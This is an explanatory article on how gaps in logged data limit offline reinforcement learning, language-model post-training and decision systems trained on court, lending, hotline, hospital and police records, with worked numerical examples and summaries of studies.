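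### When coverage is not enough

A good model cannot always make up for missing cells. Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved in 2020 that the number of records needed to estimate a policy's value can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even when the value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features and the log covers all the features well.

Data can cover every feature without covering every situation-action pair. The additive model of the hospital has features for severity and drug, and the three filled cells cover both. But even if that model were correct, its prediction for the empty cell would combine three estimates and have a larger standard error than any of them. Over a sequence of steps, each prediction is used to compute the one for the previous step. If every step multiplied the error by 1.5, twenty steps would multiply it by about 3,300, and offsetting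 that increase would take about 11 million times as much data.

Good coverage of the pairs themselves isn't always enough either. According to Jiang and Xie, Dylan Foster and colleagues settled this question in 2021 by showing that accurate evaluation can be infeasible even when C is bounded and the candidate value functions include the correct one.

This is surprising, because in ordinary prediction a learner can test the candidates on fresh data and keep the most accurate. Value functions are harder to test. Suppose patients who receive a drug move to a good or a bad condition with equal probability, and that all patients in good condition recover while none in bad condition do. The correct values are 0.5 at the start, then 1 or 0. An obvious test compares each value with the one that follows it:

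| Candidate | Start | Good | Bad | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The test picks the wrong candidate because it counts the first step's real unpredictability as error in the correct one. If many patients started in the same situation, the analyst could average what followed before making the comparison, and the problem would disappear. But when every patient is different, the log shows only one continuation for each, whereas a simulator could run the same patient twice. Jiang and Xie call this the double-sampling problem. Because of it, standard methods can't choose between even two value functions, one of them exactly right, without further assumptions. The problem also makes it hard to use the log alone to choose settings such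 as the size of a neural network.

### Assumptions that restore learning

Jiang and Xie rely most on the assumption of Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any candidate value function gives another candidate. The candidates must include more than the correct value function, because the learner passes through many incorrect ones on the way, and the model has to be able to represent each update.

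A small example shows what happens otherwise. There are two situations and no rewards, so all true values are zero. The first situation leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and the log contains both steps equally often. The model must score the second situation twice as high as the first. It can represent the true values, but each update calls for giving both situations the same score. The model can't do that unless the score is zero, and the closest fit multiplies the old scores by 1.2 times the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, the scores grow by 8% per round, and an initial error of 1 exceeds 2,000 after 100 rounds. The log has no gap, and more data would not help. A model that could score the two situations separately would shrink the error by at least 10% per round after the first.

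When completeness holds, coverage gives the guarantees in the formulas above. If the true values of all candidate policies are among the candidate functions, the pessimistic guarantee needs completeness only for the comparison policy. But completeness is hard to check, and using a more flexible model may not help achieve it. Adding functions also adds updates that the model must be able to represent, so a larger set of functions can violate completeness even when a smaller one satisfies it.

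Jiang and Xie also describe a method that doesn't need completeness. It uses a second set of candidate functions, which must include the correct ratio between how often the policy visits each pair and how often the log contains it. The method weights the Bellman errors by a candidate ratio and averages them without squaring, so chance errors in opposite directions cancel. Since it doesn't know which candidate is correct, it looks for a value function whose average error is small under all of them, which is difficult with neural networks. One version finds a good policy when the log covers only the best policy, but the data it needs grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall. Halving the shortfall would take 64 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual square-root rate.

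Neither assumption provides any information about severe patients on B. The ratio is infinite for them, and completeness concerns only whether the model can represent values.

### Mistaken omissions

Pessimism carries the logging policy's omissions into the learned policy. Suppose 90% of severe patients would recover on B. Giving B to everyone would be worth 0.82, but the pessimistic learner stays with the mixed policy, which is worth 0.72. A larger log of the same kind doesn't help, because the penalties on the filled cells shrink towards zero while the empty cell keeps its score of zero. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even when the true value there might be high.

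Deploying the learned policy can make the gap worse. If doctors had kept giving B to one severe patient in a hundred, the hospital would eventually have had enough records to learn whether B worked. Once it follows a policy that gives all severe patients A, it records no new cases of B in that group. This turns a practical violation into a structural one, which retraining on the new records will not undo.

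A hospital could also be cautious by limiting regret instead of using pessimism. It would then choose B for all patients, but that would expose every severe patient to an untested drug.

As with trimming, the effect of staying close to the log depends on why the doctors avoided B. If they had a good reason, staying close prevents harm and can even protect against wrongly recorded rewards. If they avoided B only out of habit, the learned policy will also avoid it for no good reason.

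## How does coverage limit the later training of language models?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further, often on responses that the model writes itself. That training depends on coverage in a slightly different sense, the probability that the pretrained model (the base model) gives to good responses. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent tries is

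1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's chance p of answering a problem correctly on each try is 0.01, 100 tries have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. That chance falls to 0.01% if p is one in a million. Pass@k is the average, over a set of problems, of the chance that k tries include at least one correct answer.

These odds matter because reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a checker scores them 1 or 0, and each answer gets the signal

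(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer to a problem fails, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one success about 8% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, about one group in 125,000 does.

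These gaps are practical rather than structural, in the terms used for logs, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. But common sampling settings create structural gaps by making some texts impossible. For example, many experiments sample only from the most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) that together make up 95% of the probability at each step.

### What average loss leaves out

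Pretraining minimises average loss, which is the average of log(1/probability) over real text. Suppose 100 prompts each have one good response. Model A has a 10% chance of writing it on every prompt. Model B is almost certain to write it on 95 prompts, but has a one in 100 million chance on each of the other five.

| Model | Average loss | Prompts solved in 1 try | Prompts solved in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
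| A | 2.30 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 0.92 | 95 | 95 |

Model B has the lower loss and is more useful without further training, but Model A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning on the last five prompts, because B would almost never succeed on them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, capture the difference with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least N times likelier under the data than under the model.

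A low coverage profile is good, despite the name. At N = 100 the profile is 0 for model A and 5% for model B. Average loss depends on the mean of the logarithm of this ratio, while the profile measures how often the ratio is very large. The concentrability coefficient depends only on the largest ratio, so a single badly covered response can make it very large. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines, up to constant factors, how well one can do by drawing about N responses and keeping the best.

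A low loss does guarantee some coverage. If the excess loss is the amount above the lowest possible, then

Cov_N ≤ excess loss ÷ (log N − 1).

For model B at N = 100, the bound gives 26%, while the true value is 5%. The bound gets worse for long responses because excess loss adds up over the tokens. Taken at face value, it implies that the number of tries needed can grow exponentially with length.

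The paper's main theorem is more encouraging. If the true distribution is among the models that training can choose from, the best-fitting model's profile shrinks as the training set grows, with no direct dependence on response length. Part of the bound also shrinks as N grows, because making a training response N times too rare lowers a model's fit by log N, and a model that did this often would not be the best-fitting one.

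Responses missing from the training set are a limited exception. If a response appears once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 500 misses it about 61% of the time. A model fitted by simple counting then gives it zero probability, which makes the average loss infinite even though the profile is only 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. Excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile did not. During training, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, and for large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did. Developers who keep the saved version with the lowest loss may therefore choose a poor starting point for later training. They propose comparing saved versions in a tournament, which favours the version for which no other version assigns at least N times as much probability to many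 held-out responses. In the experiment, the tournament selected better versions than choosing by loss.

The theorem shows only that a model inherits the coverage of its training text. The theorem assumes that the text contains good responses to the task reasonably often. The profile also compares whole responses, so it can look bad even if the model reaches the right answer by a different route. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs.

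### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Many responses have no automatic check, so developers collect human preferences. A reference model writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that each response has a reward r and

probability that a beats b = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The result is a log of comparisons between responses that the reference model tends to write. Rewards for other responses are extrapolations.

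The online method fits a reward model to this log, has the language model write new responses, and trains it on their predicted rewards. The logarithmic penalty from offline reinforcement learning, with strength β, discourages drift from the reference model, which serves as the logging policy here. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on the recorded pairs, without a reward model or new responses. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

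Researchers had described the two approaches as equivalent in theory. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that they can differ when coverage is partial. Its counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference model generates only the first two. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same proportion. The lost probability goes to the third response, which nobody has rated.

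This can happen even if the rewards that DPO implies for the first two responses are nearly right. If β is 0.1 and both rewards are too low by 0.01, each of their probabilities is multiplied by e^(−0.1), and the model writes the third response 9.5% of the time.

To rule this out, DPO needs all-policy concentrability, which Song and colleagues call global coverage. If every policy is a candidate, the concentrability coefficient is at least the number of possible responses, which is 10^60 for 20-word responses from a 1,000-word vocabulary.

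The online method needs less coverage because it measures drift on the model's own responses. Suppose the predicted rewards lie between −R and R. The reference model has no penalty, so the trained model can score higher only if its average log ratio to the reference model is at most 2R/β. The data therefore need to cover only policies within this limit. The limit is still loose, since with R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20, which allows a single response to become e^20 (about 485 million) times more likely.

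Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a drift penalty to DPO, measured on fresh responses that nobody had rated. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, average drift fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. This supports the idea that fresh responses help, although the win rate was below published results for the full online method.

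But fresh responses show only how far the model has drifted, not whether people would like them. The scores still come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, and training favours responses that the reward model overrates. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the logarithmic penalty is too weak to prevent this. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

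In the earlier hospital example, estimation errors led to a policy that gave drug B to 96% of severe patients despite the logarithmic penalty. With the combined penalty at the same strength, the same errors would lead to a policy that gave B to about 0.9% of them.

For language models, the method changes one line of DPO, and its guarantee needs only single-policy concentrability. But the guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 if the maximum reward R is 5. The best penalty strength also depends on quantities that are unknown in advance. Like other forms of pessimism, the method discourages good responses that the reference model rarely writes.

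### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In mathematics and programming, software can check answers directly, so training doesn't need a learned reward model. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with rewards from these checks teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model's solve rate within 128 tries was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's.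 The pattern was the same for programming and visual problems.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.20 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.90 and 0. Average accuracy on one try rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces these losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, like the second one.

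When a model gets many tries at a problem, it can succeed by lucky guessing rather than ability. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it answered from a school mathematics set, and for five of six from AIME. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests, so guessing probably doesn't explain the overall result.

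The other evidence is weaker. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave their tokens fairly high probabilities on average. This check used only two problems, and an average can hide a crucial step that is very unlikely. In a 1,000-token solution, a token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%, but it could make the whole solution almost impossible to sample.

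Later experiments found similar patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on one try by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the trained model solved 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random tries, but it also solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random try, so they were not especially hard for it.

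Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where the improvement arises. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

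So the base model can carry out much of the reasoning if something else chooses its tokens at a few points, but that doesn't mean it could already choose them itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's own most likely tokens at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The borrowed tokens also changed the text that followed, and the solutions became almost twice as long.

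### Building new procedures from old parts

The main early evidence on the other side came from ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* itself used staged training to solve an entire family of synthetic problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

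*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Its mathematics scores began to rise again when the number of tries per problem was raised from 16 to 512. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, 16 tries contain a success 15% of the time and 512 contain one 99% of the time. More tries also make an update less likely to lower the probability of correct answers that weren't sampled. Too little sampling therefore at least partly caused the plateau. Higher scores alone don't show that the base model couldn't have found the same answers with enough tries.

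Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a cleaner test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because they generated all the pretraining data themselves. They taught a small model rules for rewriting strings of letters one step at a time. The model then had to reduce a string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the step-by-step solution on harder problems.

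At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 tries per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the trained model could turn "bae" into "a" in one step, which no pretraining example had done.

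The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the harder circuits even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

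These are the best demonstrations of something new, but the length limit affects how to interpret them. The pretrained model had learned the individual steps and might have solved some of the problems with a higher limit, but it lacked a procedure short enough to fit. Failing 1,024 times also doesn't prove that success is impossible, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 5% of the time.

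The contents of the pretraining data still mattered a great deal. When the reduction steps appeared in the data but seldom one after another, reinforcement learning did not reliably discover the shortcuts. Making the steps more common without chaining them together didn't help. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar dependence. Models that had learned to reason only forwards stopped improving at about 60% accuracy, and those that had learned to reason only backwards stopped at about 50%, while a model that had learned both could learn which to use.

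Worked solutions from an outside source can help a model solve problems that reinforcement learning alone does not teach it to solve. Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then gave the models a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the edge of what they could solve, followed by more reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Some of that gain may come from the worked solutions alone. Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's solutions improved results at every number of tries.

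Most of this evidence fits a middle position, in which short training mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but longer or better-staged training can teach it to combine familiar steps into procedures that the base model would almost never write. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit for the largest systems.

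### New attempts add to the log

A model that writes and checks its own attempts is no longer learning from a fixed log. Each attempt adds a new action with a real outcome, and success on one problem can enable the model to solve the next.

Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model gets each right with probability 0.01. It then has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the full solution, so training on that problem alone would almost never begin. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises its probability to 0.5, the chance of a full solution becomes 12.5%, and 16 tries have an 88% chance of including at least one success. Low starting coverage limits which problems training can begin with and how quickly it can proceed, but it doesn't necessarily limit what the model can eventually learn. The same arithmetic applies if coverage is low because developers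 deliberately removed training text.

This route requires a reliable check and problems easy enough for the model to solve some early on. In preference training, a reward model can score millions of fresh responses, but this adds no human judgements, so errors remain where the reward model's data has gaps. Even a correct check of the final answer can reward bad steps. In the letter-rewriting task, a solution could break the rules and still earn full reward if it ended in the right letter.

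Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two ways of learning from such attempts. A model trained to copy every successful solution also learned the invalid steps in those solutions and kept producing many of them. The other method, GRPO, compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were more common in the failures. The resulting model produced far fewer invalid steps.

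## What have gaps in real logs done to systems trained on them?

A language model can fill a gap by writing another answer and checking it, but a court can find out what a jailed defendant would have done only by releasing them. Likewise, a bank can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by making the loan. Courts' and banks' logs therefore contain outcomes only for the people they chose to release or lend to. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls such data selectively labelled, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. A new system also has to be tested on these data, and D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that they come from the decision system the new one is supposed to improve.

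Selective labels can cause both confounding and coverage gaps, which people often treat as one problem. Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants with identical files and releases the 100 who seem calm in court. Of those released, 20% commit a new offence, but 50% of those jailed would have done so if released. A model trained on the log predicts 20% for defendants with this file, when the true rate would be 35% if all were released. The error comes from confounding by calmness, which nobody recorded, rather than from a coverage gap, since the log has plenty of outcomes for such files.

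Now suppose the judge jails everyone charged with murder. The charge is in the file and the judge has no hidden reasons, but the file doesn't show how any of these defendants would have behaved if released. The model has to extrapolate, so its prediction could be too high or too low, even if the file also recorded calmness.

The murder example is realistic. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. They argue that the standard corrections for selective data often fail, even when the file contains everything the judge knew, because those corrections require positivity, which is violated when some defendants have no chance of release.

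### Judges who differ in leniency

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) whether an algorithm could decide which defendants to jail before trial better than judges do. If judges jail people partly for good reasons that are missing from the file, jailed defendants are more dangerous than released ones with the same file. An algorithm trained on released defendants then underestimates how much crime the jailed ones would commit, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

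To deal with this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and that some judges release more people than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction that uses the same differences. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random, so that the two groups are alike on average even in ways nobody recorded. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 154 offend. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900, has the algorithm jail the 200 it considers riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 700 offended. If 120 did, compared with the strict judge's 154, the algorithm chose the extra people to jail better than the strict judge did. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what jailed people would have done.

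But contraction can only test how an algorithm performs when added to a lenient judge's decisions. The 100 people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout the test, although an algorithm working alone might release some of them.

Lenient judges' records also give tighter bounds on the offence rate if courts released everybody. The rate would be between 27% and 37% based on the lenient judge's records, depending on the 100 unknown cases, compared with 15.4% to 45.4% based on the strict judge's. Because defendants are assigned to judges at random, the narrower range applies to both groups. Narrowing it further would require more assumptions or an even more lenient judge, and no judge's records can show what defendants whom every judge jails would have done if released.

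*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable. This assumes that the assignment affects whether a defendant goes free but has no other influence on the outcome. The assumption could fail if, for example, lenient judges also set stricter curfews for the people they release.

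In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. However, these gains were simulated, not observed in a court that followed the algorithm. To cut crime while jailing the same number of people, the algorithm must free someone a judge had jailed for each extra person it jails, and the log has no outcomes for the people it frees. The contraction comparison is stronger evidence, but on a narrower question.

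Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. Kleinberg and colleagues mention violent crime and racial inequity. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm may therefore have a different goal, not be making a mistake.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats confounding and coverage as separate problems. When the judge may know more than the file contains, it derives a range of possible results for certain ways of scoring errors. To get a single number, it assumes both that hidden information did not affect whose outcomes were recorded and that strict overlap holds. The fixed pretrial risk scores discussed earlier meet the first condition but not the second.

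### A lender that approved some loans at random

Lenders usually see only the repayments of people they accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) also includes borrowers whom the lender Monedo would normally have rejected, because Monedo had approved a sample of small loans in Spain at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

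| Applicants | Number | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as usual | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected | 18,047 | unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

Kozodoi and colleagues treat the difference between 39% and 66% as evidence of the bias that comes from learning only from accepted applicants. The difference is in the expected direction, but if the counts reflect the lender's usual approval rate, it is too large for rejections alone to explain. Even if every rejected applicant had failed to repay, the rate among all applicants would be only 58%, so rejections can account for at most 19 of the 27 points. Chance error in the random sample is about one percentage point, so the sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps because it came from a different period.

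Such a log has a gap but no confounding if the lender always followed a score based on recorded facts. It is also confounded if staff sometimes overruled the score because of a court judgment missing from the model's data. Reweighting can't fill the gap, and Kozodoi and colleagues point out that it can't correct for hidden facts either.

In one simulation, a large gap developed as a lender repeatedly retrained its scoring model on the loans it had approved. After 500 rounds, the accepted applicants included nobody with a value between −3 and 1 on one characteristic, although the most common value among all applicants was in that range. Testing a model only on accepted applicants also overstates its accuracy.

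One response is to guess the missing outcomes, which lenders call reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues first leave out the rejected applicants least like accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like accepted ones, because they would add little. A logistic regression model then labels some of the remaining applicants, only where it can predict the outcome with high confidence, and the process repeats. They chose this simple model partly because models built from decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the values in their training data. They still conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve scoring.

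They found more benefit in changing how lenders test a model. They assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome, with a probability taken from an earlier score, and then measured the model's performance. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. Using this method to choose the approval rate raised estimated profit by about 8%. But the earlier scores may come from a model trained on accepted applicants, so the method works only if those scores are roughly right for rejected applicants.

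Random approvals deal with both confounding and the gap, because they don't depend on hidden reasons and they include applicants of every common kind. They are also expensive, since about 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad, some 530 more than at the usual rate of 39%.

### A hotline that follows up only worrying calls

In bail and lending, the log contains outcomes for people who seemed safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a log that instead contains outcomes for calls that seemed risky. It came from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County that receives over 15,000 calls a year. Workers decide which calls to investigate, and only for those calls does the log show whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within the next two years. A model trained on these cases could score a call too high when almost any worker would dismiss it, because its training data included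 no harmless calls of that kind.

De-Arteaga and colleagues fill part of the gap with the workers' judgement. They train a model to predict whether workers will investigate a call, which is possible because the log contains that decision for every call. If the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5%, they assume the workers are right and label the call harmless.

They tried this on 83,311 referrals, the first for each child, with over 800 variables each. The extra labels made no difference to overall accuracy. The original model already gave fairly low scores to the calls that workers confidently dismissed, and there were few such calls. The researchers then altered the data so that confident dismissals were common and always correct. The model trained only on investigated calls then did badly on the dismissed ones, but this showed only when the test data included them. The experiment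 shows that an ordinary test can miss this kind of failure, but it doesn't show that the county's data had led to one.

The method also assumes that workers who agree are right. If they share a prejudice against certain families, the method treats their biased judgments as correct. It also leaves confounding among the remaining cases unchanged. If a worker investigated one of two similar calls because of something in the caller's voice, comparing the two calls in the log is still misleading.

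### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the log because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below the average.

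The log therefore contained very little evidence of what happens to asthmatic patients who don't get that care, but the model was supposed to help decide who could go without it. The model underestimated these patients' risk. Caruana and colleagues don't report by how much, and no one can work that out from the log unless it includes enough asthmatic patients who were treated as outpatients.

This is mainly a coverage problem rather than confounding by a hidden trait. Asthma was among the 46 characteristics in the file, but intensive care was not. The model predicted each patient's risk under the care that such patients usually received, which is reasonable if the hospital keeps providing that care but dangerous if it uses the prediction to withdraw it. Adding a column for intensive care would have shown that the file had almost no asthmatic patients treated without it, but wouldn't have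 supplied the missing data. A pessimistic learner using that column would probably have kept asthmatic patients in intensive care. Confounding could still affect the groups with more data, for example if doctors admitted patients who looked sicker in ways that the file didn't record.

Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, since asthmatic patients in the test data got intensive care too. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. In one dataset, a network gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. They worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody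 had noticed, such as a lower risk for pregnant women.

Some twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each characteristic, plus terms for a few pairs, so a doctor can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

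The heart rate curve had another kind of gap. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had entered normal or unmeasured rates as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. The gap came from how staff filled in the form, so the remedy was better records rather than a change in treatment.

An expert can use medical knowledge that isn't in the log to repair the asthma curve, either setting it to zero or redrawing it to show a higher risk. Setting it to zero may not be enough, because asthmatic patients would then get the same score as otherwise similar patients, and related characteristics such as wheezing could still be linked to lower risk. A false pattern that agreed with doctors' expectations would also be much harder to catch by inspection.

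Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to get better data. Without such an experiment, an observational study can show that the log is unreliable for predicting how asthmatic patients would fare as outpatients, but not how many of them would die.

### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software, unlike the pneumonia models, influences the log it learns from. It uses past crime records to send officers to particular districts, where they create more records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this loop with a simple mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

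In a simplified model, a city has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to that district. If the officer discovers a crime there, somebody adds another ball of the same colour. The proportion of balls of each colour is the software's current estimate of that district's share of crime, and ideally it would settle at the true share.

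Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. The urn's proportions eventually settle, but not necessarily at half and half. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, red ends up at about 62%, give or take 1.5 points. The officer goes to A more often and so finds more crime there, and the new records show the same imbalance as the old ones.

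If a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, an evenly split urn gives B 52.4% of new balls on average, which is its true share of the crime. But once B holds 52.4% of the urn, the officer visits it more often and it receives 54.8% of new balls on average. The odds that the next ball belongs to B are always 1.1 times B's odds in the urn, so the urn can't settle at any mix of the two colours. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100% in the long run.

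That run can be extremely long. If we ignore chance, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour needs about 3.5 billion discoveries in A before B holds 90% of the balls. When two districts are this similar, the old records and early luck would in practice matter far more than the runaway effect.

Ensign and colleagues also used data from Oakland that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The police records contained 609 incidents in the busiest district and 7 in another, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based on public health data put daily drug-use incidents in those districts at 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for the police records to reflect the actual difference in drug use.

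In a 1,000-day simulation based on these figures, the urn eventually sent the officer only to the busiest district, although sending the officer there on 61% of visits would have matched the estimated crime. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that learns only from recent records. This keeps the urn small, so new discoveries change its proportions much faster.

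Residents' reports reduce the problem because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. When reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends about 66% of patrols to the busier district instead of the correct 61%, a much smaller error than sending them all there. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies between areas and types of crime.

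They also propose correcting the discoveries by drawing another ball from the urn before adding a new one, and adding the new one only if the colours differ. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, this discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. The chance of adding a ball for A is then 0.9 × (A's crime rate) × 0.1, and for B it is 0.1 × (B's crime rate) × 0.9. The visit rates now affect both chances equally, so only the crime rates make them differ. This is inverse propensity weighting done by deleting records instead of reweighting them.

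Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a widely used policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the predictions varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the estimated crime rates. The corrected predictions stayed around those rates but were still noisy.

The correction works only if officers keep visiting both districts. It accounts for the gap in the data but not for errors in what officers record during visits. If they search more people per visit in A, they will find more offences there even when the crime rates are equal, and the corrected software will still predict more crime in A. These results come from a model and simulations, so they show how software can produce a runaway loop but don't measure how much any police force's patrols were distorted.

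A recommendation system can create the same kind of loop if it learns from clicks on its own recommendations. An item with a low predicted click rate rarely appears, so the system collects little data that could correct the prediction if it is wrong. Some random recommendations, like those in the fashion site's log described earlier, prevent this. They do a shop little harm, since a poorly chosen recommendation usually leads to nothing worse than a missed click.

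## Can an agent be made safe by choosing what its log covers?

Engineers can choose what a log covers to try to make a trained system safer, though nobody created the gaps in court, hospital and police records for that purpose. If an offline learner avoids actions that its log doesn't contain, then leaving out dangerous actions should keep the learner from taking them.

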